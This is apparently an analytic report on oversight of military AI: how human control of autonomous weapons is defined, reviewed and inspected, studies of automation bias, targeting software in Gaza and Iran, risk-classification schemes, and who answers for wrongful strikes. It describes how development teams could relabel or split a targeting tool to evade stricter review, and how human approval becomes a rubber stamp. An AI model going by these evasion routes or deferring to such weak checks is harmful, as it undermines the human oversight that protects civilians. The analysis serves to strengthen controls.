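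Hepworth and colleagues instead propose "meaningful human command". They take the term from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who meant something like an advance directive, in which patients state what treatment they would accept. Hepworth and colleagues base their version on mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to achieve it. A machine would likewise act by itself within the commander's intent. They argue that direct control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that it fails when an enemy jams the communications link.

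| Term | At design | At planning | At the moment of firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Controls that trained operators understand, and limits on time and area | A commander decides to use the weapon, within the law and the rules of engagement | Nobody has to approve each target |
| Meaningful human control | Predictable behaviour and a way to intervene | Operators know the weapon and the setting | Someone can follow events and has time to stop the attack |
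| Context-appropriate human involvement | Depends on the intended use | May consist of setting the weapon's limits | Live supervision in some settings only |
| Meaningful human command | A machine that can keep to a commander's intent | The commander states purpose, limits and acceptable risk | The machine decides within those limits |

Tan describes a hard case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. Under the US definitions, the drones were semi-autonomous when sent against a group that an operator had picked, but they would arguably be choosing their own targets once they began to search. Meaningful human control would probably rule out the search if jamming had cut the link to the drones, since nobody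 could see the new situation or stop the attack. Under the British wording, limits on area and time might be enough to allow the search. Meaningful human command would allow it as long as the commander's purpose was to destroy the formation.

The commander could avoid much of this difficulty by deciding in advance that, if the formation breaks up, the drones may search two square kilometres for ten minutes and must then return. The commander can then make the judgement during planning, when there is time for it. This doesn't help if a tank crew surrenders or a column of refugees enters the area.

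Meaningful human command also has a weakness that Hepworth and colleagues partly document. They select six principles of mission command and list only risk acceptance as clearly applicable to machines. They list mutual trust as not applicable, and the other four (understanding, intent, orders and initiative) as applicable only in some contexts. A lieutenant whose orders no longer make sense can usually work out what the commander would have wanted, and armies rely on this when they delegate. A machine that can't do this needs much narrower limits.

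### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The detailed American rules are in the January 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. It applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons throughout the department, from design to use. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive excludes cyber tools, unarmed vehicles, mines and anything that isn't a weapon system. It also doesn't bind the CIA, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out, although the CIA has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

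The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Nor does it require a "human in the loop", a phrase that, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted before the 2023 revision, never appeared in Pentagon policy. Its main safeguard is a senior review:

1. Before formal development, three officials have to approve the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that it allows appropriate human judgement and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time and area that the commander intends, and otherwise break off or ask an operator.
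2. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the one for research. The three now look at what trials have demonstrated, including whether trained operators understand the controls and whether engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon that misbehaves.
3. A later version goes through both stages again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

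Several types of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the legal one. Supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they engage equipment rather than people, and so are supervised weapons that defend drones. The ship's gun that shoots down missiles would fall under the first exemption.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons probably matters more, because it depends on how the armed forces intend to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Tan describes Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. If the drones have no mode intended for autonomous use, they need no senior review. Commanders are not allowed to switch them to autonomous use later without approval, but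 a rule and perhaps a line of software are a much weaker barrier than a missing sensor.

The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or put an end date on a waiver. The design standard and the legal review would still apply, but the service that wants the weapon would judge whether it met the standard.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much effect the review has. As of 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo it, according to Breaking Defense. When DefenseScoop asked about particular weapons for *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon declined to comment. Congress should know more, since a law passed for fiscal 2025 requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons through 2029.

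The June memorandum gave the Pentagon until 3 September 2026 to update the directive. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as pending, and no new version appears to have been published since. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon must notify the armed services committees of any change within 30 days and explain it, so the committees may have seen a new version. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) concluded in March that Hegseth's January strategy had "apparently" removed the requirement of human judgement. This seems too strong, because the White House ordered an update of the directive in June, which suggests that officials still regarded it as in force.

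The directive does not cover the launcher-finding tool if it only advises officers, but it would cover the same software as part of a weapon system, because its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes cueing targets to an operator. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. That makes sense, because wrongly nominating a target is equally dangerous in either case. But it would require frequent reviews, since some part of a chain built from dozens of programs changes almost every week.

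### Conditions an inspector can check

An officer's signature on a strike order proves that the officer approved it, and very little about whether any thought went into the approval. Five conditions come closer to showing that somebody exercised judgement:

- Time: the officer has long enough to do the check in the busiest hour of the day.
- Information: the officer sees evidence that did not come from the tool, and knows how old it is.
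- Understanding: the officer knows how often the tool is wrong and what it tends to get wrong.
- Authority to refuse: the officer can reject a target without asking anyone, and silence counts as a refusal.
- No penalty for refusing: rejections do not count against the officer in appraisals, postings or daily tallies.

At the launcher headquarters, the 95% tool flags 590 vehicles a day, and only 95 of them are launchers. Three officers working eight hours each have 1,440 minutes between them, or about 2.4 minutes per flag. If only one of them is on duty at a time and a convoy produces 60 flags in an hour, that officer has one minute for each. Officers can free up time for harder cases by dismissing obvious mistakes quickly. If 400 flags are plainly buses or fuel tankers and take 30 seconds each, the officers have about six and a half minutes for each of the other 190.

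More time is of little use if the officer has no evidence besides the tool's output. A 95% confidence score doesn't add any, because it comes from the same tool. The Cove's article describes a hypothetical Australian officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an ally's AI, and a legal adviser who has 30 seconds to give advice. It proposes a short script for the adviser, whose first question is whether the target is lawful on evidence the headquarters holds "independent of the AI". An officer who can't answer that question has no basis for disagreeing with the tool's recommendation.

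An inspector can easily test whether officers understand the tool by asking them what share of its flags are right. An officer who answers "95%" when the true share is about 16% isn't ready to approve strikes with it.

The log of refusals is a good test of the last two conditions. Since 495 of the 590 flags are wrong, careful officers would reject about 84% of them. If they reject only 20%, they are approving 472 vehicles, of which at least 377 are not launchers. Inspectors can also add known false flags to the queue and count how many the officers reject. Senator Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would help by requiring records of what operators did as well as of the system's data.

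Penalties are the hardest to detect, because a commander can discourage refusals without punishing anybody, simply by asking every morning how many targets the night shift approved. Wrong refusals are also more likely to be noticed than wrong approvals. If an officer rejects a real launcher and it fires on friendly troops, the whole headquarters will hear about it, but a strike on the wrong lorry may never be discovered. Reviewing a sample of approvals as closely as the refusals would partly correct this imbalance.

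### How readily people defer to machines

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine despite contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a suggestion from a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

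If this pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make matters worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign knowledge at random, so people who know more about AI may differ in other ways. The participants were also members of the public with no lives at stake. The result is a good reason to test officers after training, but only a weak reason to shorten the training.

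Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to recall which was which and decide whether to launch a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When it disagreed, most participants changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The task was deliberately hard, and it is sensible to listen to an adviser you believe is competent when you are unsure of your own memory. The experiment is therefore fairly close to the situation of an officer who has one blurred image and a minute to decide, but less close to that of an officer who can call for a second sensor.

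Evidence about soldiers is thinner. Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lushenko and Sparrow, who found that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in a team where people direct the machines than in one where machines direct the people. This result doesn't show how often cadets would catch a wrong recommendation, and people who formally direct a machine may still approve nearly everything it suggests.

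There is some evidence from combat that operators defer to automated systems. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, later found that the batteries' operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The operators were professionals and the system had been tested for years, but two incidents are too few to estimate how often operators defer.

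When most flags are wrong, even a little deference to the system leads to many mistaken approvals. If the officers at the launcher headquarters approve all 95 correctly flagged launchers and catch 90% of the false flags, about 50 false flags still get through, so about a third of the approved targets are mistakes. If the officers catch only half of the false flags, that share rises to 72%.

### Targeting software in Gaza and Iran

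The best-known accounts of such checks in wartime concern Israel's Lavender. The Israeli military has acknowledged that Lavender exists and that it used the system. Most other details come from an investigation that Yuval Abraham published in +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, based on accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected fighters, that about 10% of its identifications were wrong, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was male.

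The Israeli military called these figures "baseless in fact". It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, meant to aid human analysis and not to replace it, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. This does not fully contradict the officers, who were describing practice. Analysts under pressure can do something much quicker than the examination a directive requires. But the six officers, all anonymous, may have seen an unrepresentative part of the war, and nobody outside the military can check their numbers. Records of how long each examination took and how many names analysts rejected could settle much of the dispute, but if the military has such records, it has not published them.

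The scale of the 2026 US campaign against Iran is better documented than the human checking of its targets. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), citing a Washington Post report, says that Central Command used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Pentagon data put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers may have had longer to decide on each one, because many can work in parallel and some targets had probably been checked long before the war. These figures can't show whether people exercised judgement without the number of checkers and the share of proposed targets they rejected.

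One strike hit a school near a military base and killed 175 people, most of them young girls. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report speculation that Claude was involved, which nobody has established. They also cite the technology scholar Kevin Baker, who instead attributes the strike to old data in Maven. The site had stopped being part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound by 2016 at the latest, and Baker writes that people then "built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal". If Baker is right, asking an officer to check the target against the database would not have prevented the strike, because the database was wrong. To catch the error, the officer would have needed a recent image and enough time to notice a playground in it.

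### Whether human approval adds care

Critics of mandatory approval make an argument that deserves a serious answer:

1. Approval takes time, and in some attacks there is none to spare.
2. People who approve machine recommendations all day tend to follow them, so the delay brings no extra care.
3. When people do overrule the machine, they are often wrong, especially under stress.
4. Requiring approval therefore costs lives on one's own side without saving any on the other.

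The downing of Iran Air Flight 655 illustrates the third premise. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew believed that an attacking fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis computer correctly showed the aircraft climbing. More systematic evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses in performance were concentrated in decision-making tasks. However, combining people and AI tended to help where the people were better than the AI to begin with.

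The argument holds for missile defence, because a sailor with 13 seconds can't usefully approve each shot. The captain has to exercise judgement earlier, when deciding whether to switch the gun to automatic and in which direction it may fire. Most of the competing terms allow this, but "meaningful human control" does so only if somebody can still switch the gun off in time.

Elsewhere, whether human review is worthwhile depends largely on how many of the machine's recommendations are wrong. At the launcher headquarters, officers who catch 90% of the false flags prevent about 445 possible strikes on ordinary vehicles every day. A tool with the same sensitivity but a specificity of 99.9% would flag 95 launchers and about ten other vehicles. If the officers caught half of those ten and mistakenly rejected 5% of the launchers, they would save about five vehicles and let about five launchers go.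 Whether the review would then be worth the delay depends on who is in the vehicles and what the launchers would hit.

Counting all errors equally, as these figures do, favours the critics. The better tool's ten mistakes might all involve school buses, and a person who recognises a school bus adds more protection than a 50% catch rate suggests. People can also consider facts that no image contains, such as a ceasefire that began an hour ago. But they can do this only if somebody tells them about it and gives them time to think, so approval without those conditions is still open to the critics' objection.

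The second premise describes a badly designed check more than a limit of human ability. An army can cap the number of flags, have officers record their own view before they see the tool's, and plant false targets to keep them alert. It could then compare the officers' decisions with the tool's on cases with known answers. If the officers still made the results worse, the army would have a reason to move their judgement to an earlier stage.

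## Matching the strictness of rules to the risk

Proportionate control means putting the heaviest requirements on the use cases that could do the gravest or least reversible harm. Capping officers' workloads, planting false targets and retesting after every update all take staff and time that no army can spare for software that fills in travel forms. Proportionate control is easily confused with proportionality in the law of war, which commanders have to judge for each attack. Officials can decide how much testing, approval and supervision a tool should have months before any attack. A commander can still launch a disproportionate attack with a tool that has passed the strictest controls.

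The main argument for matching strictness to risk is that reviewers are scarce. Suppose a ministry has 378 AI use cases, the number the Pentagon counted in February, and spends 20 working days reviewing each. That takes 7,560 days, or a year's work for about 34 people. If it instead spends 60 days on each of the 40 most dangerous uses and two days on each of the others, it needs about 14 people, and the dangerous uses get three times as much scrutiny. The drawback is that somebody has to guess which uses are dangerous before anyone has studied them closely, and a dangerous tool wrongly judged safe gets only two days of review.

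### What makes a use risky

A classification can draw on at least six factors:

- Severity: how bad the worst plausible error would be.
- Reversibility: whether anyone can undo the harm. A pay office can refund a soldier it has underpaid, but nobody can undo a strike on a bus.
- Closeness to the use of force: how many separate human decisions lie between the output and a strike.
- Autonomy: how much the system does before a person looks at the result.
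- Time to correct an error: Meerveld and Lindelauf (2025), in *Context is Everything*, contrast underwater vehicles, which often have to identify a threat in real time, with satellites, whose operators usually have hours or days to avoid a collision.
- Exposure to an enemy: whether somebody gains by making the tool fail.

Averaging scores for the factors can hide serious risks. Suppose officials score each factor from 1 to 5, with 5 the most worrying. An unarmed drone that carries rations to the front might score 2 for severity, reversibility and closeness to force, and 5 for autonomy, time and exposure. Software that analyses warnings of a nuclear attack might score 5 for severity, reversibility and time, 3 for closeness to force, 2 for exposure and 1 for autonomy. Both average 3.5, although the drone could lose a crate of food and the software could help start a nuclear war. A better method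 is to let severity and reversibility set a use's minimum class, and let the other factors only raise it.

### Australia's control measures and control models

The Australian Department of Defence requires staff to match controls on AI to its likely and potential consequences, including unintended ones, but has no risk classes. Under its policy, the use of AI must be lawful and follow five principles: individual accountability, attention to the effects on people, explainability, reliability and security, and design that reduces unintended bias and harm.

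Control measures are layers of policy, training, testing and review that apply from a system's research to its retirement. A control model describes how people and the AI work together while the system runs. A person may approve or supervise its actions, people and machines may work as a team, or machines may work with other machines. At the launcher headquarters, having an officer check every nomination would be a control model, while a trial counting the false flags officers catch would be a control measure.

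The official accountable for the system at its current stage makes sure that the control model is appropriate, and has to document and accept the risks and limitations. This works well for varied systems because the official can weigh all six factors, and there is no threshold that a system can be kept just below to avoid stricter controls. But two officials could give the same tool very different controls and both comply. An inspector can check that the official recorded a decision but would struggle to show that the controls were too weak, so "proportionate" is closer to a principle than to a guardrail.

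### Risk levels and approval ranks in the UK

In Britain, more senior officials oversee military AI uses that carry more ethical risk. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, requires staff to give every AI use case one of five ethical risk ratings, based on how bad the harm would be and how likely it is. The organisation that runs the project, such as the Army, oversees minor and moderate risks and may delegate them. Major risks go to a department-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants, or exceptionally to ministers. AI used for "kinetic effects", meaning physical attacks, gets special attention, as do novel and contentious uses.

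Staff must repeat the risk assessment and update the rating when a project's scope changes materially. They must also halt a system that is already doing severe harm until they can manage the risk.

The rating measures residual risk, which is the risk that remains if the controls work as intended. This makes some sense, because a well-guarded weapon is safer than an unguarded one and ministers can't examine everything. But it lets a team lower its rating by assuming that its own controls work. At the launcher headquarters, five times as many false flags get through if officers catch half of them instead of 90%. A team that assumes 90% could win approval from a junior official who has no reason to test the assumption. The ministry could rate a tool as if it had no controls until a trial has measured how well they work.

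JSP 936 contains no list of forbidden systems, because the UK Ministry of Defence judges a system more by how it works than by what it is for. The reasoning goes back to the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which compares AI to electricity. Planners of a new ship deal with the dangers of electricity through design and testing, rather than starting by asking whether it makes the ship unsafe. On this view, limits set at the planning stage would be arbitrary and soon out of date. The argument is persuasive for most uses, but less so for a decision to launch nuclear weapons, where no design could be tested under real conditions. The ministry accepts that some concepts may turn out to be impossible to deliver responsibly, but its risk scale has no level at which a system is always refused.

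### The American framework of October 2024

The Biden administration did write such a list. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited nine kinds of use, including tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights, and removing the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision on nuclear weapons. Some of these prohibitions were conditional. For example, agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike if they had tested it rigorously and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

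The tier below the prohibitions covered high-impact uses, where the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision that could create significant risks to, among other things, safety, human rights or national security. Agencies had to presume that certain uses were high-impact, such as classifying a person as a suspected terrorist to inform action against them. A separate category covered decisions about federal staff, such as hiring and promotion. The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to Directive 3000.09.

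For a system labeled high-impact, the agency had to compare benefits with risks, test the system in a realistic setting and, as far as practicable, have someone outside the development team evaluate it. It also had to train operators, guard against over-reliance and keep monitoring the system. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time, but had to tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. Departments also had to publish the number of waivers every year. These limits are considerably tighter than those on the waiver in Directive 3000.09, which has no end date.

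The framework lapsed with the rest of the earlier guidance in June 2026. The White House ordered a replacement by 3 September, but no agency appears to have published one. EPIC objects that the new memorandum contains no prohibited or high-impact categories. The categories may return, because the replacement is supposed to match the government's civilian AI rules where appropriate. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which contains those rules, still requires risk management for high-impact uses. For now, American national-security agencies have no common public list for classifying their uses of AI.

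### The Dutch proposal to adapt rules to context

Meerveld and Lindelauf, two Dutch researchers, start from NATO's principles for responsible AI and argue that each one requires different things in different operations. Their framework sorts operations by three questions:

- Where: on land, at sea, in the air, in space or in cyberspace.
- What kind: offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, or service and support.
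- When: in peace, in the "grey zone" of hostile acts short of war, or in high-intensity war.

Five places, five kinds and three phases give 75 contexts. Transparency at sea might mean showing an operator the software's estimate of how likely an object is to be a mine. In space, it might mean keeping a record so that engineers can trace a calculation afterwards. Software that defends a country's electricity grid in the grey zone has to stop intruders without cutting off civilians' power or escalating a dispute, so its designers would need to involve civilian agencies.

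The framework's best feature is that it lets a tool's rules change when a war starts, even if the tool stays the same. But it doesn't rank contexts by danger, so a chatbot that drafts supply reports and a program that clears helicopters to fly could both count as service and support in peacetime. Applying six NATO principles to 75 contexts would also require 450 interpretations, which nobody is likely to write. Meerveld and Lindelauf concede that real missions often span several contexts, which they suggest combining. A ministry could more easily use the three questions as a checklist when it sets the conditions for one use case.

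### Three uses under three schemes

Japan's scheme is simple by contrast. Its defence ministry published the *Responsible AI Application Guideline* (2025) for research and development of defence systems. According to Asia Business Daily's *Japan Announces First 'AI Weapons Guidelines'*, officials begin the review by labelling a weapon high-risk if its AI can identify a target and immediately attack it, and low-risk if human judgement is involved in the attack.

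The table gives the likely results for three uses. The American column applies the rescinded framework, and the British ratings are estimates.

| Use | UK (JSP 936) | US framework of 2024 | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts reports | Exempt if the risk from its drafts is low | Not high-impact, unless it is the only means of producing finished intelligence | Probably not covered |
| Maintenance predictor | Minor or moderate, higher if it replaces inspections | High-impact only if it replaces inspections | Low-risk, if covered |
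| Launcher-finding tool | Major or above, lower if officers' checks prove effective | Probably high-impact | Low-risk, if covered |

The maintenance predictor's class depends on how mechanics use it. A mistake wastes a few hours of work if the predictor only adds inspections to the normal schedule. But if it lets mechanics skip inspections, its prediction becomes a principal basis for a safety decision, and a mistake could bring down a helicopter.

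The schemes differ most in how they treat the launcher-finding tool. Japan's test is based only on autonomy, so an officer's approval puts the tool in the lower class even if the officer has one minute to decide and no other evidence. The American definition would probably have covered it, since a nomination can be a principal basis for a strike. But the list of presumed cases mentioned classifying individuals, which covers a system like Lavender more clearly than one that classifies vehicles. A team could have argued that its tool only points officers to lorries worth a second look.

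The classes also have different consequences, since a British rating determines who approves the tool, while the American label determined what work the agency had to do. The launcher tool needs both senior approval and required tests, because approval doesn't add any tests, and completing the tests doesn't mean that anyone with enough authority has accepted the remaining risk.

### A harmless tool that feeds a strike

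Suppose an army uses AI to update a map of buildings for its lorry drivers. One building in 500 has the wrong label, and a driver who looks for a warehouse and finds a school loses ten minutes. Any scheme that ranks tools by risk would rank this one low. Then the targeting staff start using the map to check what a building is before they strike it. If they strike 50 buildings a week and nobody catches the wrong labels, they will hit a mislabelled building about once every ten weeks.

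One remedy is to give any output that enters a strike decision the same class as the decision. Applied literally, this would put weather forecasts and email in the top class. The American "principal basis" test is narrower, but it could exclude the map, because officers would say they relied mainly on intelligence about the enemy. A better test is whether anyone would notice an error in the output before the strike. The map can stay in its low class if a recent photograph would reveal the playground, but it needs the same testing as a targeting tool if it is the only check.

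JSP 936 comes close to this. It advises that when an AI advises an operator, staff "should" identify other sources of information so that they can judge how much influence the AI has. But in British policy "should" means good practice, and "must" is reserved for duties. JSP 936 does require documents and images made with AI to be labelled as such. Adding "not tested for targeting" to the label would give targeting staff a reason to stop and ask questions.

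### A model with a thousand uses

The White House anticipated in its 2024 memorandum that shared, multi-purpose AI models might replace many separate tools. If officials class such a model by its most dangerous use, nobody can draft a letter with it until it has passed the tests for targeting. If they class it by its typical use, someone will eventually use it to rank targets when it has been approved only for work like drafting letters. Classing every use separately avoids both mistakes, but users can create a new, unclassed use just by typing a request.

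Even drafting is not always low-risk. According to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*, Emil Michael described having AI draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. If the report concerns weapon failures and the draft omits one, the people who oversee the weapons may never hear of it.

The most practical approach is probably to approve related low-risk uses together and set limits on them. A chatbot, for example, might have no access to targeting data, and its approval might exclude decisions about whom to attack, detain or dismiss. Any use outside those limits would need a separate risk rating. Screening a thousand proposed uses with five minutes of questions each would take about 83 hours. If 50 of them then needed a four-day full review, that would add 200 working days, which a large ministry could manage. Reviewers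 could also read a random sample of requests each month to check whether people stay within the limits.

Testers can save more time by reusing results. A framework from the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, maps similar use cases so that one set of tests can serve several. This works well for summarising two kinds of supply report. It is riskier when one use is summarising supply reports and the other is summarising intelligence reports, because an enemy may have planted false information in the intelligence reports.

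### Describing a system into a lower class

If a low rating takes a week to approve and a high one takes six months, teams will be tempted to make their systems sound less risky. The launcher tool could become "imagery management software". Its developers could also split it into a program that detects vehicles, another that ranks them and a third that sends the list to the targeting staff, and have each rated separately. Some of this would be done in good faith, because people who have worked on a tool for two years usually think it is safer than outsiders do and, as Tan shows for autonomous weapons, the definitions leave room for disagreement.

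Japan's system is exposed to this problem. The Japan Times points out that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects, and that the guideline's effectiveness depends on how much companies disclose about their AI. Japan's civilian ministries have a partial remedy. According to Digital Watch's *Japan strengthens generative AI procurement guidelines*, a chief AI officer in each ministry must assess the risk class with the project's planners, using a set assessment tool. The officer works for the same ministry but has not spent years building the system.

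JSP 936 makes it harder to hide a dangerous mode because staff must analyse the effects on people of every mode and level of autonomy a system has, even if nobody plans to use it. They must also consider how failures could spread between connected systems, which should catch a tool that a team has split into three. The Pentagon has begun related work in policy "sandboxes", which GAO describes as interagency efforts that compare AI use cases with existing policy to find gaps and risks. These could identify a targeting tool that falls outside the weapons directive because the tool controls no weapon.

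Random checks would help catch low ratings that are wrong. If an independent reviewer re-rates 30 randomly chosen low-class systems and agrees with every rating, the 3/n rule suggests that fewer than about 10% of the low ratings are wrong. A reviewer who finds a wrong rating should check the same team's other systems. A ministry could also put every tool that names possible targets in a high class by default and require trial results from the team before lowering it. Faster high-class reviews would reduce the temptation to rate systems too low, because a team that expects an answer in four weeks gains much less by calling its targeting tool imagery software.

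## Who answers when something goes wrong

Risk ratings determine who approves a system. If a strike then kills the wrong people, somebody has to answer for it, which can mean any of four things:

- Legal liability: a court can punish a person or order a state to pay. Criminal courts usually require proof of intent or knowledge. A state answers for the conduct of its armed forces even if no individual committed a crime.
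- Command responsibility: a superior can be criminally liable for subordinates' crimes. Article 28 of the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, reproduced in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*, covers military commanders who knew or "should have known" about crimes by forces under their control and failed to take reasonable measures to stop or report them.
- Professional accountability: an employer judges whether people did their jobs properly. The consequences range from retraining to dismissal, and nobody has to have committed a crime.
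- The duty to explain and repair: the state finds out what happened, tells the victims' families, compensates them and fixes the cause. It can owe all of this even if nobody was at fault.

In October 2015 the crew of an American aircraft mistook a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for another building and attacked it, killing 42 people. The US military disciplined 16 people and made payments to families. It prosecuted nobody, on the grounds that the attack was unintentional.

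### The responsibility-gap argument

Some philosophers think that nobody may be to blame when a learning machine goes wrong. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that an operator who follows a machine's manual normally takes on responsibility for the results, because the manual describes what the machine will do. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. But no manual can fully describe a machine that keeps learning. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building chose it.

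Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Together, the two papers make this case:

1. It is fair to blame people only for what they could control and foresee.
2. Programmers can't control or foresee everything a learning weapon will do.
3. The commander who sent the weapon didn't choose its target.
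4. Blaming the machine makes no sense, because it can't suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Nobody can therefore fairly be blamed for what the weapon does.
6. It is wrong to fight with weapons that leave nobody answerable for the dead, so armies shouldn't use them.

Only Sparrow draws the last conclusion. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders can't fully control them but too immature to be blamed. He accepts that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for now, but thinks a version of it returns when a pilot relies on software to tell friend from foe. An officer who relies on the launcher-finding tool is in a similar position.

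The argument depends on how precisely people have to foresee the harm. Nobody at the launcher headquarters can predict which bus the tool will mistake for a launcher, but anyone who has read the test results knows that it will mistake some. Matthias rejects this reasoning, because a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee that a given lift won't fail. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that under negligence law, a person has to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. A driver who speeds past a school can be negligent without knowing which child will run into the road. The legal view seems right for any system with measured error rates. Matthias has a better case when a weapon keeps learning after testing ends.

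### Replies to the argument

Even then, someone chose to field the weapon. Sparrow considers this reply and grants that an officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that shells will land in the wrong place. He objects that holding the officer responsible for weapons' choices becomes unfair as weapons choose more for themselves. But the officer can answer for deciding to use the weapon there, with those tests and limits, without answering for everything it did. If that decision was careful and the result was bad luck, perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same is true of many accidents with ordinary weapons, and Sparrow objects only to weapons for which typically nobody can be held responsible.

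Another reply is that command responsibility already covers bad supervision. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, would treat AI systems as "digital subordinates" of the commander. Some features of the doctrine suit AI well. According to the ICRC, superiors can be liable for failing to keep informed, but they have to take only the steps within their power. But commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes, and software can't form the intent that a crime requires. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) concludes that the doctrine makes the accountability problem worse. It finds state responsibility easier to establish, because the officers who authorise a weapon are organs of the state. It also cites Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts", which would make states answer for harm from autonomous weapons where no individual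 had criminal intent.

Cho (2026), in *Piercing the Algorithmic Fog of War*, would keep the focus on individuals but shift the burden of evidence to superiors, since opaque software makes their fault hard to prove. This would be hard to reconcile with the Rome Statute, which gives defendants the right not to have the burden of proof reversed. *Command Responsibility* (2021) suggests a more practical use of the doctrine, as a model for commanders' duties. Commanders would have to inform their forces about an autonomous weapon, limit the time and area in which it operates, and investigate whenever it behaves unexpectedly. An inspector could check whether they had met these duties without having to prove a crime.

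Armies can also assign responsibility in advance. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing accept "blank check" responsibility for whatever the machines do. This could work for professional accountability, since ministers sometimes resign over failures they didn't cause. It is a poor basis for imprisoning someone, because volunteering for punishment doesn't make a person guilty. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole military unit accountable, people and machines together. That suits the duty to repair harm, but in a unit of 200 people, each person could assume that somebody else will answer for it.

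### A wrongful strike at the launcher headquarters

One afternoon the launcher headquarters strikes a bus and kills 30 people. Version 5 of the tool, installed a week earlier, had flagged the bus as a launcher. Investigators find the following:

| Person | What they knew | What they could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Version 5 flags half of all buses | Warn the army or hold back the update |
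| Tester | On average, the tool flags 5% of vehicles that aren't launchers | Sort the results by vehicle type and fail the version |
| Buyer | The contract set only an average error rate | Require results by vehicle type and disclosure of known faults |
| Commander | Officers had one minute per flag in the busiest hour, after the commander lifted the cap on nominations | Restore the cap or add staff |
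| Reviewing officer | The tool's score and one blurred image | Reject the flag or ask for another image |

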